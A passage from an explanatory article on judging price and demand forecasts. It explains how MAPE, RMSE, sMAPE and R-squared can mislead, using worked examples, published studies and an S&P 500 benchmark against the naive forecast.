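The six monthly prices printed in the paper range from 3,014.93 to 3,140.87 rupiah. If the price stayed within that range, any forecast inside it would be off by at most 4.2% and would count as investor-grade. Amalia and colleagues also report that the price moved between 2,600 and 4,400 rupiah from 2020 to 2022, which would make it much harder to keep errors within 5%. They acknowledge that the model's practical use remains hypothetical because they didn't test a trading strategy.

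### Some series are easier to forecast than others

Gilliland objects to fixed standards mainly because they don't account for how difficult a series is to forecast. SAS's *The "avoidability" of forecast error (Part 2)* (2013) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a rough guide to this difficulty. When it is extremely low, even a naive forecast will be quite accurate. It is about 1.3% for the ten test prices. A high value is harder to interpret because some of the variation may follow a seasonal pattern that a good model can predict.

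*The perils of forecasting benchmarks* (Gilliland, 2012) describes a hypothetical Company X with the lowest forecast error in an industry survey. Consultants study its methods and other companies copy them. But its error is low only because its demand is very steady. A naive forecast would have had an even lower error, so Company X's methods made its forecasts worse.

A fixed target can also discourage the people who have to meet it. In *Mike Gilliland: The BFD*, a column about goals for 2012, Gilliland criticizes the rule that every product must have a MAPE below 20%. Forecasters may give up or manipulate the figures if demand is too volatile to meet the target. If demand is steady, a naive forecast can meet it, so they have little reason to do better. Gilliland proposes that forecasters instead aim to do no worse than a naive forecast on the same data. Managers may dislike this goal because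 nobody can know in January what MAPE it will require by December.

There is still a case for comparing forecast errors across companies. Jain argues in *Benchmarking forecast errors 2023 2024* that errors cost money through excess stock and lost sales, and that a company with above-average errors should find out why. This is reasonable as long as one acceptable explanation is that the company's demand is harder to forecast. Kolassa, however, finds the existing surveys seriously deficient and advises companies to look for benchmarks within their own organization.

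### Closeness and skill

A low MAPE can still be what someone needs. Forecasts can be close enough to the actual values to be useful even if they are no better than a simple alternative (that is, even if they have no skill).

Suppose the ten prices are for a raw material, and a buyer has to set each day's budget the day before, to within 2% of the actual cost. The naive forecast is never off by more than 1.02%, nor the two-day average by more than 1.53%, so either is accurate enough. The buyer has no reason to care that neither is any good at predicting direction, or to pay for a more sophisticated model. But a low MAPE doesn't guarantee that a forecast will always stay within the limit. The constant forecast has a MAPE of only 1.10%, yet it is off by 2.04% on the eighth day.

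How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what its errors cost. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* points out that a company might accept large errors for a product if they have little effect on the cost of its inventory. A forecast can also show considerable skill and still be too inaccurate for the buyer. If the naive forecast for another material has a MAPE of 20%, a model with a MAPE of 10% halves the error, but it won't keep the budget within 2%.

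A trader already knows today's price and makes money only by anticipating how it will change. *Forecasting Crude Oil Price Using Event Extraction* (2021) argues that a forecast with small errors may not be enough to make a profit, because predicting the direction correctly matters more. The size of the moves also matters, since one large loss can cancel several small gains.

In the ten-day example, every move is one dollar. A trader who traded one share a day based on the two-day average would have gained a dollar four times and lost a dollar five times, losing one dollar overall before fees. The constant forecast would have earned two dollars, despite its higher MAPE. With the naive forecast, the most accurate of the three, the trader would never have had a reason to buy or sell.

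## How the unit and level of a series determine the size of RMSE

RMSE doesn't divide errors by the price, so it avoids MAPE's problem with high price levels. For the envelope with one share and 900 dollars in cash, the naive forecast's RMSE is still 1.00 dollar.

However, RMSE depends on the unit. If we multiply every price and every forecast by a positive constant $c$, each error grows by the same factor, and so does the RMSE:

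$$\text{RMSE}(c\,y,\; c\,\hat{y}) = c \times \text{RMSE}(y,\; \hat{y})$$

Quoting the share in cents turns a price of 101 dollars into 10,100 cents and an error of 1 dollar into 100 cents. The naive forecast is the same, but its RMSE rises from 1.00 to 100. Its MAPE stays at 1.00%. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that converting a series from one currency to another has the same effect on RMSE and MAE.

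### What an RMSE of 0.1 or 50 means

An RMSE of 0.1 or 50 can't be judged small or large on its own, so the table compares both with the RMSE of a naive one-day-ahead forecast. The exchange rate figure comes from Nau, and the S&P 500 figure comes from *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, which tested forecasts from September 2021 to July 2025.

| RMSE | Series and unit | Naive RMSE | RMSE ÷ naive RMSE |
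|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Euro, in dollars | 0.00775 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | Share in the example, in dollars | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 50 | Share in the example, in dollars | 1.00 | 50 |
| 50 | Share in the example, in cents | 100 | 0.5 |
| 50 | S&P 500, in index points | 53.16 | 0.94 |

An RMSE of 0.1 would be very poor for the exchange rate but almost implausibly good for the share price. An RMSE of 50 would be far too large for the share price in dollars, but slightly lower than the naive forecast's RMSE for the S&P 500.

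Knowing the unit and the level still isn't enough, because prices at the same level can differ in how much they move. For the naive forecast, the RMSE at a horizon of $h$ days is roughly

$$\text{RMSE}_h \approx \text{level} \times \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility. (The factor of 0.8 in the formula for MAPE is missing here because RMSE, like volatility, is based on squares.) A share near 100 dollars with a daily volatility of 0.25% has a naive RMSE of about 25 cents one day ahead. With a volatility of 3%, it would be about 3 dollars. A model with an RMSE of 1 dollar would therefore be four times as far off as the naive forecast for the first share, and only a third as far off for the second.

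### Errors that grow with the price

An error of 1% is 1 dollar at a price of 100 dollars and 10 dollars at a price of 1,000. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *A Novel Method for Stock Forecasting based on Fuzzy Time Series*, give the example of two prices that are forecast to rise by 2% but rise by 1%. If the price starts at 1,000, the forecast is 1,020, the actual value is 1,010 and the RMSE is 10. If it starts at 10,000, the RMSE is 100. The MAPE is 0.99% in both cases. They conclude that a high RMSE may result from a bad forecast or just from large numbers.

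Their own results are hard to interpret for this reason. They compare their method with an older one for forecasting TAIEX, Taiwan's main share index, in November and December of each year. One version of the older method had an RMSE of 131 points in 2000 and 52 points in 2003. The method may have worked better in 2003, or the index may have been lower or the market calmer, and we can't tell which from the RMSEs alone. The paper also averages the RMSEs for 1999 to 2004, so the result for 2000 counts two and a half times as much as the result for 2003.

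The same problem can arise within a single series. Suppose a price grows tenfold during a test period, and the forecasts are always off by 1%. If half the errors are 1 dollar and the other half are 10 dollars, the RMSE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 10^2}{2}} = 7.11$$

The later errors make up 99% of the total squared error, so the RMSE almost entirely measures how accurate the forecasts were after the price had risen. The effect is milder for the S&P 500, which rose from about 4,500 to 6,000 points in the test period, but a 1% error at the end still added about 1.8 times as much to the total squared error as a 1% error at the start.

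One remedy is to replace prices and forecasts with their logarithms before calculating the RMSE. Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher at Lancaster University, calls this practice standard in a comment published with Armstrong and Collopy (1992), *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*. Switching from dollars to cents then adds the same number to every logarithm, which cancels when we subtract the forecast from the actual value. Taylor notes that the result is essentially a percentage error. For the naive forecast in the ten-day example, it is about 1.00%. Taking logarithms makes RMSE independent of the unit, but the result, like MAPE, is small for any price that moves in a narrow range.

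### How one large error affects RMSE

Even when the price level hardly changes, a few days with large errors can determine most of the RMSE because it squares the errors. If a forecast is off by 1 dollar on nine days and by 10 dollars on the tenth, its MAE is 1.9 and its RMSE is 3.3. The 10-dollar error makes up 53% of the total absolute error and 92% of the total squared error.

RMSE therefore combines two things, the average size of the errors and how much their sizes vary:

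$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of } |e_t|$$

The mean squared error equals the square of the mean absolute error plus the variance of the absolute errors. If a forecast is off by 1 dollar on nine days and by 10 dollars on the tenth, the sum is 3.61 + 7.29 = 10.9, which gives an RMSE of about 3.3 dollars. A forecast that is off by 3.3 dollars every day has about the same RMSE, so a reader who sees only the RMSE can't tell which kind of error occurred.

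This matters for prices because they occasionally jump on unexpected news. Suppose a share falls by 10 dollars on one day out of ten, and both the naive forecast and a model miss the fall completely. On the other nine days, the naive forecast is off by 1 dollar and the model by only 50 cents. The model's RMSE is just 3% lower than the naive forecast's (3.20 versus 3.30), although its MAE is 24% lower (1.45 versus 1.90).

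Removing the worst days would make the comparison clearer, but Taylor considers this dubious in finance, where dramatic price changes are real and have important consequences. Reporting MAE alongside RMSE keeps those days in the data and shows how much they affect RMSE.

### Five series out of 1,001

Differences in level and the squaring of errors cause the most trouble when researchers combine many series in one RMSE. The best-known case comes from the forecasting competition that Makridakis and colleagues reported in 1982. The statistician Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate method tested because it had the lowest RMSE. Another statistician, Chris Chatfield, re-examined the data in 1988 and, according to Armstrong and Collopy, found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, attributes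 Zellner's conclusion to large errors in those five series.

Suppose a method is off by 1 unit on each of 996 series and by 100 units on each of five series with much larger values. Its RMSE over all 1,001 series is 7.14. A second method halves the error on the 996 smaller series but is still off by 100 units on the other five, and its RMSE is 7.09. A third method matches the first on the 996 series but is off by 99 units on the five large ones, and its RMSE is 7.07. Reducing the error by 1% on the five large series therefore lowers RMSE more than halving it on the other 996.

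*Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), by Robert Fildes and Spyros Makridakis, who led the competition, similarly found that when a method had a low mean squared error, this was due solely to a small number of series, because the series differed in scale. In a comment on Armstrong and Collopy, Chatfield wrote that averaging raw squared errors across series can be "disastrous" and that readers should disregard the competition's results for this measure. He argued that converting one series from dollars to pounds should not affect which method is best overall.

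Sometimes the series with the largest values are the most important. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a business that cares about the total dollar value of its sales and so may be right to give expensive products more weight. But the business should then choose the unit for that purpose. In the competition, the series came from many different sources, so their relative sizes had nothing to do with their importance.

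### Do RMSE rankings hold up on new data?

Chatfield's finding concerned one set of series. Armstrong and Collopy tested whether a ranking of forecasting methods by RMSE would be similar on other series. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition and divided each group into five subsamples of about 20 series. In each subsample, they ranked the methods, 11 for the annual series and 13 for the quarterly, by each of six error measures.

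If a measure is reliable, the methods that rank highest in one subsample should also rank highest in the others. Armstrong and Collopy checked this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three of the measures gave these average correlations between subsamples:

| Forecasts | RMSE | MAPE | Better than a random walk |
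|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Eight quarters ahead | −0.13 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| One year ahead | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Six years ahead | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The last column is based on the share of forecasts that were more accurate than the naive (random walk) forecast. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, knowing which methods had the lowest RMSE in one subsample did not help predict which would have the lowest in another. Armstrong and Collopy estimated that RMSE would need 170 annual series, and MAPE 49, to be as reliable as the share of forecasts better than the random walk was with 18.

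Forecasters seem to have moved away from RMSE. Armstrong cites a 1981 survey in which 48% of academics and 33% of practitioners preferred RMSE, making it the most popular of seven measures. In a 1995 survey of 207 forecasting executives, 52% used MAPE and only 10% used RMSE.

The study is a strong argument against combining raw RMSEs from different series, but it doesn't make MAPE a good measure for prices. Reliability means that a measure ranks methods consistently, not that a MAPE of 1% is impressive. The most reliable measure was the share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast, but it ignores the size of the errors. A method that is slightly better than the naive forecast on most series and far worse on the rest could still score well.

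The RMSE in Armstrong and Collopy's test suffered from both squaring and differences in scale, so the study doesn't show that squaring errors is always a mistake. When they divided each method's errors by those of the random walk forecast, a measure based on squared errors (Theil's U) and one based on absolute errors ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations above 0.99. This suggests that scale was the bigger problem. Armstrong and Collopy also caution that their conclusions may not apply to a single series.

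### Dividing RMSE by the mean, the range or the standard deviation

The usual way to remove the unit is to divide the RMSE by some typical quantity in the same unit. The result is a normalized RMSE, or NRMSE. Researchers use the name for several different calculations, which give very different figures for the ten test days:

| RMSE divided by | Naive | Average of last two | Constant 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
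| Mean price (100.30 dollars) | 1.00% | 1.15% | 1.30% |
| Range (4 dollars) | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| Standard deviation of prices (1.27 dollars) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.03 |

Someone who wanted to promote the two-day average would report 1.15% rather than 0.91. All three calculations rank the forecasts in the same order, because each row divides every RMSE by the same number. Comparing forecasts of the same prices therefore doesn't require normalizing, which is meant to make an error figure meaningful on its own or comparable across series.

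Dividing by the mean doesn't achieve this for prices, because it has the same fault as MAPE. With 900 dollars in the envelope, the two-day average's 1.15% would become 0.12%. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* adds that dividing by the mean of past values may not work when the mean changes over time. If a price has grown tenfold, the result depends heavily on how much of its history the forecaster includes.

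Dividing RMSE by the range avoids the envelope problem, because adding cash doesn't change the range. But the range depends on only two days, the highest and the lowest, and it tends to grow with the length of the test period. On a random walk, making the period four times as long roughly doubles the typical range. One-day errors stay the same size, so the normalized RMSE falls by about half although the forecasts are no better. In the long S&P 500 test period, the range was at least 1,500 points, so the naive forecast's RMSE of 53.16 was at most about 3.5% of it, far below the 25% in the ten-day example.

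The standard deviation uses every price in the period, so it is less sensitive to single days. It is also the RMSE of a forecast that predicts the mean of the test period every day, so a result below 1 is better than that forecast. The two-day average's 0.91 looks much less impressive than 1.15%, and the constant forecast does not get below 1. However, the mean of the test period is also the benchmark in Lapide's percent of variation explained, and it has the same weakness when prices drift.

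### Why R-squared is high for drifting prices

R-squared, often described as the share of variation that a model explains, follows directly from the RMSE divided by the standard deviation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{standard deviation of prices}}\right)^2$$

R-squared is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that predicts the mean every day. Over the ten test days, it is 0.38 for the naive forecast, 0.18 for the two-day average and −0.06 for the constant forecast.

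These values are low only because the test period is short. Consider a random walk whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 dollar. The naive forecast's RMSE is about 1 dollar however long the test lasts, because each forecast looks only one day ahead. Meanwhile, the price wanders further and further from its mean. Over $n$ days, the expected variance of the prices around their mean is

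$$\frac{n^2-1}{6n} \approx \frac{n}{6}$$

For ten days this is 1.65, close to the 1.61 of the test prices. The two-day average misses each new change and also half of the previous one, so its expected squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the errors and the variance equal their expected values, R-squared develops as follows:

| Test days | Standard deviation of prices | R² of naive | R² of two-day average |
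|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 0.940 | 0.925 |
| 1,000 | 12.91 | 0.9940 | 0.9925 |

The two-day average has a 12% higher RMSE than the naive forecast in every row. After 1,000 days, both appear to explain more than 99% of the variation in the price, although neither can predict any change in it. Even a forecast with four times the naive forecast's RMSE would have an R-squared of 0.90. If the price also drifts steadily up or down, its values spread out more, and R-squared eventually gets even closer to 1.

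Some researchers report the correlation between forecasts and actual values, or its square, which they call R-squared. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* gives a correlation of 0.9973 for the naive forecast of the S&P 500 and 0.9971 for each of five linear regression models. It warns that the correlation is often above 0.99 for any model that predicts a value close to the last price, so it does little to distinguish good models from bad ones.

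Correlation also fails to measure bias. Adding 50 dollars to each of the ten naive forecasts in the example would raise their RMSE from 1.00 to 50.01 dollars, but their correlation with the actual prices would still be 0.69. Armstrong advises against using R-squared for time series forecasts, partly for this reason.

A high R-squared on the data used to fit a model is even weaker evidence. Armstrong cites a 1979 study by Elliott and Baier, whose models of interest rates had R-squared values as high as 0.996 on past data but did worse than the naive forecast when forecasting one month ahead. Armstrong also cites Ames and Reiter (1961), who picked economic series at random and tried to explain each one with two to six others, also picked at random. With 25 years of data, they could usually "explain" more than half of the variation.

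A simple check is to calculate R-squared for the daily changes instead of the prices. The errors are the same, because predicting a price of 101.50 dollars when the last price was 102 means predicting a change of −0.50. But the benchmark is now the average change, which is zero in the ten-day example. The naive forecast's R-squared falls from 0.38 to 0, and that of the two-day average falls from 0.18 to −0.33. The R-squared values for the changes are a much better indication of what the forecasts add to the last known price.

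### When RMSE is a good choice

RMSE can still rank forecasts of the same series over the same period. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every forecast's RMSE by 100, so the order stays the same. Chatfield calls the competition's averages disastrous but considers mean squared error perfectly reasonable for a single series. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend RMSE or MAE as the best option when all the series have the same scale.

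Forecasters have to agree on what they are predicting. Clements and Hendry (1993) warn in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that rankings based on squared errors can change when researchers transform the data, even if the models are equivalent. Suppose two forecasters predict the next two daily changes of a price. The first is off by +1 dollar on both days, and the second by +1.20 and −1.20 dollars. The first has the lower RMSE for the changes, 1.00 against 1.20. The first forecaster's errors add up, so the forecasts of the price are off by 1 and then 2 dollars, while the second forecaster's errors cancel on the second day. For the price itself, the second forecaster therefore has the lower RMSE, 0.85 against 1.58.

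RMSE is also useful when large errors do disproportionate harm. Armstrong and Collopy mention floods, power shortages and the cash flow of a financially weak company, where one big miss can be worse than many small ones. They rate RMSE as more relevant to decisions than the other five measures they tested, because it gives the size of the error in a unit managers can use. Armstrong later objected that planners and decision makers should assess the economic consequences of errors, and that forecasters shouldn't build them into the error measure.

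Whether RMSE suits a decision depends on how costs grow with the size of an error. Suppose one forecast is off by 2 dollars on each of ten days, while another is off by 1 dollar on nine days and by 10 dollars on the tenth. If every dollar of error costs a buyer 1 dollar, the first forecast costs 20 dollars and the second 19, so the buyer should choose the second, which has the lower MAE. If the cost in dollars is the square of the error, the totals are 40 and 109 dollars, so the first, which has the lower RMSE, is much better. If the buyer loses money only when an error exceeds 15 dollars, the two forecasts are equally good, and neither MAE nor RMSE is relevant to the choice.

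## Which forecasts MAPE and RMSE reward

Next month's sales might be 10, 20 or 60 units, each with some probability, but the forecaster has to pick one number. The best number depends on the error measure, so a forecaster judged on MAPE should submit a different forecast from one judged on RMSE.

### Mean, median and weighted median

RMSE rewards forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. As with the random walk, moving the forecast away from the mean by $d$ adds $d^2$ to the expected squared error.

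MAE rewards forecasting the median. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one unit of error for each outcome below it and removes one for each outcome above it. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast has half on each side.

The same reasoning applies to MAPE, except that one unit of error counts for more when the outcome is small. The best forecast is therefore the median of a density proportional to $f(y)/y$, where $f(y)$ is the probability density of the outcome $y$. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) calls this the median of order −1. Dividing by $y$ gives small outcomes more weight, which pulls the forecast down.

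The three can be far apart. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, gives an example in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$:

| Measure | Best forecast | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Mean | $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$ | 4.5 |
| MAE | Median | $e^{\mu}$ | 2.7 |
| MAPE | Weighted median | $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ | 1.0 |

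All three forecasts come from the same, perfectly correct knowledge of the probabilities.

### Forecasting a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, illustrate the effect with an ordinary six-sided die. The average roll is 3.5, so someone who always forecasts 3.5 will be too high about as often as too low. These are the errors to expect over many rolls:

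| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 2.50 | 59% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.83 | 52% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 61% |
| 3.5 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 81% |

When forecasting the roll of a fair die, RMSE is lowest for a forecast of 3.5. MAE is lowest for every forecast from 3 to 4, because all of them are medians. MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 2, which is too low for four of the six faces.

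A forecast of 2 has the lower MAPE because 2 is the weighted median. The six faces have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The 1 has less than half of this total, but the 1 and the 2 together have 1.5, which is more than half. Rolling a 1 contributes most to the difference between the two forecasts. A forecast of 3.5 is then off by 250%, which accounts for 42 of the 71 percentage points in its MAPE, while a forecast of 2 is off by only 100%.

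A company that rewards a low MAPE therefore gives its forecasters a reason to aim too low. SAS warns that this could lead to chronic shortages and poor customer service. *Error measures* describes the temptation to apply a "fudge factor" that cuts every forecast from the software by, say, 10%. Even without such adjustments, a company that picks its forecasting software by MAPE will tend to pick a method that forecasts too low. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* calls this tendency systematic and says that few practitioners know about it.

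### Matching the forecast to the measure

Gneiting shows how badly a mismatch can distort a comparison. In a simulation of a highly volatile asset with a long-run average of 1, three forecasters predict the asset's value one day ahead, 100,000 times. A statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and always forecasts the true mean for that day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

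The statistician has the lowest mean squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist has a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about 95% lower. The statistician's MAE is higher only because the statistician forecast the mean, which doesn't minimize MAE. Forecasting the median would have reduced it to 0.86. To minimize MAPE, the statistician would have had to forecast practically zero every day, which gives a MAPE of 100%. All three forecasters' actual MAPEs were far higher because the asset was often worth almost nothing.

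Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and then use a measure that rewards it. Kolassa (2020) makes a similar argument in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. Researchers and companies often reward different forecasts because they use different error measures. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 *International Journal of Forecasting* that scored forecasts, of which 21 used squared errors and 8 used percentage errors. In a 2007 survey of organizations, 9% used squared errors and 44% used percentage errors.

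The choice of error measure also matters when a company adds forecasts together. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two products with independent sales that average 2 units each. The means add up to 4 units, the mean of total sales. The best forecast under MAPE is 0.69 units for each product, or 1.39 together, but 2.67 units for total sales. A company that judges every forecast by MAPE can't expect its product forecasts to add up to its forecast of total sales.

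Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which researchers compared methods by MAE after training only their own model to minimize absolute errors. They trained the competing models on squared errors, so those models forecast the mean, even though MAE rewards forecasts of the median.

### How often the choice changes the ranking

In practice, the choice of measure often makes little difference to which method ranks first. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) found "only small discrepancies" between measures in a large empirical study, especially between those of the same type, such as two percentage measures. Fildes and Makridakis had already argued in *Forecasting and loss functions* that there was little evidence that fitting and judging a model by the same measure would affect such comparisons. They also considered using the same measure for both impractical,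 because people use the same forecast for many purposes.

*QuitoBench* (2026) ranked forecasting models by MAE and by mean squared error on 232,200 forecasting tasks. The rank correlation between the two overall rankings was 0.73. The best model and the three worst kept their places, and only models in the middle changed position. Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *ModelRadar*, similarly note that the same model ranks best on most measures if the sample is large enough.

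These findings are consistent with Gneiting's. The pessimist's forecast is designed to be far too low, whereas ordinary forecasting methods are designed to land near the middle of the possible outcomes. If all the methods in a comparison have roughly the same target, the one that gets closest will usually do well on every measure. A company can't rely on that agreement if its forecasters have learned that aiming low improves their MAPE.

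### Too high, too low and symmetric MAPE

MAPE's bias toward low forecasts is related to a limit on their percentage error. If actual sales are 10 units, a forecast of zero, the lowest possible, is off by 100%. A forecast of 50 is off by 400%, and the error from forecasting too high has no upper limit. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, credits Armstrong with pointing out this asymmetry in 1985.

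Makridakis gave a different example in 1993. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 33%. Swapping the two numbers raises the error to 50%, although the difference is still 50. Chen and colleagues object that this isn't what Armstrong meant, because the swap changes the actual value. For any one actual value, MAPE treats equal misses equally. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both off by 10%. The asymmetry is easy to get wrong, and Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler stated it backwards.

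The proposed repair was to divide by the average of the forecast and the actual value. For positive numbers, this symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{(y_t + \hat{y}_t)/2}$$

Swapping 150 and 100 no longer changes the error, which is 40% either way. No error can exceed 200%. Armstrong proposed a version of this measure in 1985, and the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions both used it.

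However, Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error*, showed that sMAPE is far from symmetric in how it treats forecasts that are too high and too low, particularly when errors are large. The reason is that a higher forecast also increases the divisor. With an actual value of 100, the errors are:

| Forecast | Size of error | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
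| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 163.6% |
| 190 | 90 | 90% | 62.1% |

Goodwin and Lawton also found that a larger error can produce a smaller sMAPE. In the table, the forecast of 190 is off by 90 but has a lower sMAPE than the forecast of 50, which is off by 50.

For the die, the best forecast under sMAPE is 4, slightly above the mean of 3.5. Its expected sMAPE is 46.2%, compared with 47.1% for the mean. sMAPE also fails when the actual value is zero, because every positive forecast then gets an error of 200%, whether it is 1 unit or 1,000. Hyndman sees little point in using sMAPE and prefers the original MAPE, where it makes sense, or MASE. He also couldn't reproduce the published M3 results with any of sMAPE's several definitions.

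### Why these faults almost disappear in a narrow range

The die causes trouble because its highest number is six times its lowest. If we add 100 to every face, the rolls are just as unpredictable, but they now range from 101 to 106:

| Forecast of the die | MAPE | Forecast plus 100 | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 102 | 1.75% |
| 3 | 61% | 103 | 1.44% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 103.5 | 1.45% |
| 4 | 81% | 104 | 1.46% |

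The best forecast under MAPE is now 103, close to the mean of 103.5. Forecasting 103 instead of the mean lowers MAPE by less than 0.01 percentage points, and forecasting as low as 102 no longer lowers it at all.

This is true of any narrow range. If all possible prices lie between $L$ and $U$, the weights $1/y$ differ by at most a factor of $U/L$. The share of the probability at or below the best forecast under MAPE is then at least

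$$\frac{L}{L+U}$$

For a share that will close between $98 and $102, this is 49%, compared with 50% for the median. For the original die it is 14%, which leaves room for a forecast much further below the median.

Kolassa's formulas give a similar result for a share with a daily volatility of 1%. If the median of tomorrow's possible prices is 100 dollars, the mean is about 100.005 and the best forecast under MAPE is 99.99. These two forecasts differ by 1.5 cents, while the typical error would be about 80 cents.

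The other asymmetries shrink too. If the actual price is 98 dollars and the forecast is 102, the percentage error is 4.08%. Swapping the two reduces it only to 3.92%, and sMAPE is 4.00% either way. The largest possible percentage error within this range is therefore almost the same for forecasts that are too high and too low.

MAPE also ranks forecasts of the same prices almost exactly as MAE does. Because MAPE lies between MAE/$U$ and MAE/$L$, the two measures can rank a pair of forecasts differently only if the higher MAE is less than $U/L$ times the lower one. For prices between 98 and 102 dollars, the MAEs would have to be within about 4% of each other.

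Ebrahim and colleagues report that MAPE and MASE ranked two forecasts differently on one type of simulated series. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle, had the lowest MAPE (2.36%). An automatically chosen ARIMA model had a MAPE of 2.86%, which is 21% higher, but it had the lowest MASE for all histories of at least 48 values. They attribute the difference in ranking to MAPE's asymmetry, but asymmetry could hardly explain a 21% gap if those series stayed close to 100, as most in the study do. A more likely reason is that the MAPEs are averages over all histories, while the MASE result covers only the longer ones. MASE also weights each series differently, because it divides by that series' own naive error.

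RMSE can reward a different forecast than MAE and MAPE do, whatever the price level. Suppose a company is waiting for a court ruling, and its share will close at 102 dollars with a probability of 80% and at 98 with a probability of 20%. The median is 102 and the mean is 101.20. MAE and MAPE both reward a forecast of 102, while RMSE rewards 101.20, even though the share won't close at that price. On ordinary days, when rises and falls of the same size are about equally likely, the mean and the median nearly coincide, so all three measures reward almost the same forecast.

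### The fault missing from the lists

Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, yet if 100 is added to each roll, always forecasting 103 gives a MAPE of 1.44%. Such a small figure is misleading because the reader has nothing to compare it with, which is a separate problem from the faults above.

Standard lists of MAPE's faults often leave this out. In the MathWorld entry *Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, Weisstein mentions zeros, values close to zero and data with different signs. Kolassa lists scales without a meaningful zero, division by zero and the different treatment of high and low forecasts. A share price between 98 and 102 dollars raises none of these problems, so someone who relied on either list could conclude that MAPE is a good measure for it.

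Some works discuss the missing comparison with a benchmark, though not always as a fault of MAPE. *Error measures* recommends simple benchmarks, but in a separate discussion of relative errors. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that most textbooks recommend MAPE, and objects mainly that it can be infinite or undefined. It proposes MASE instead, which also includes a comparison with the naive forecast. Chen and colleagues say directly that figures such as a MAPE of 1% are hard to interpret without a benchmark.

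## Published price forecasts that did not beat yesterday's price

A published forecast can have a small error and still be worse than repeating the last price. Chen and colleagues point to two examples from stock market research. Wei and colleagues reported an average RMSE of 84 for forecasts of stock indices and claimed their model was better than several earlier ones, but the indices moved by 83 on average. Esfahanipour and Aghamiri reported a MAPE of 1.3% for a price that moved by about 1.2% a day.

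An average move of 1.2% means the naive forecast had a MAPE of about 1.2%, so the model's errors were about 8% larger by that measure. The RMSE comparison is less clear. If 83 is the average size of the changes, it is the naive forecast's MAE, and the naive RMSE was probably higher. If the changes were normally distributed, the naive RMSE would be about 104, and the model, with an RMSE of 84, would have beaten the naive forecast. Chen and colleagues are right that 84 means little by itself, but we would need the naive RMSE for the same days to know whether the model did better.

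### Forecasting the S&P 500 one day ahead

Hari Sitaula and Joseph Opitz of Montana Technological University make that comparison in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They used daily closing levels of the S&P 500 from January 2006 to July 2025, fitted their models to the first 80% of the data, and tested them on the last 966 trading days. The models received the latest close and eight other inputs, including a volatility index, interest rates, unemployment and indicators calculated from past prices.

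Sitaula and Opitz compared five kinds of linear regression with two kinds of neural network that process data in sequence: the recurrent neural network (RNN) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an RNN variant designed to retain information for longer. Because a network's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers it starts training with, they trained each of 24 network configurations 30 times and averaged the errors for each configuration.

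| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | MAPE | Correlation with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Best RNN (three layers) | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| Best LSTM (one layer) | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |
| Worst network (one-layer RNN) | 58.79 | 0.922% | 0.9967 |

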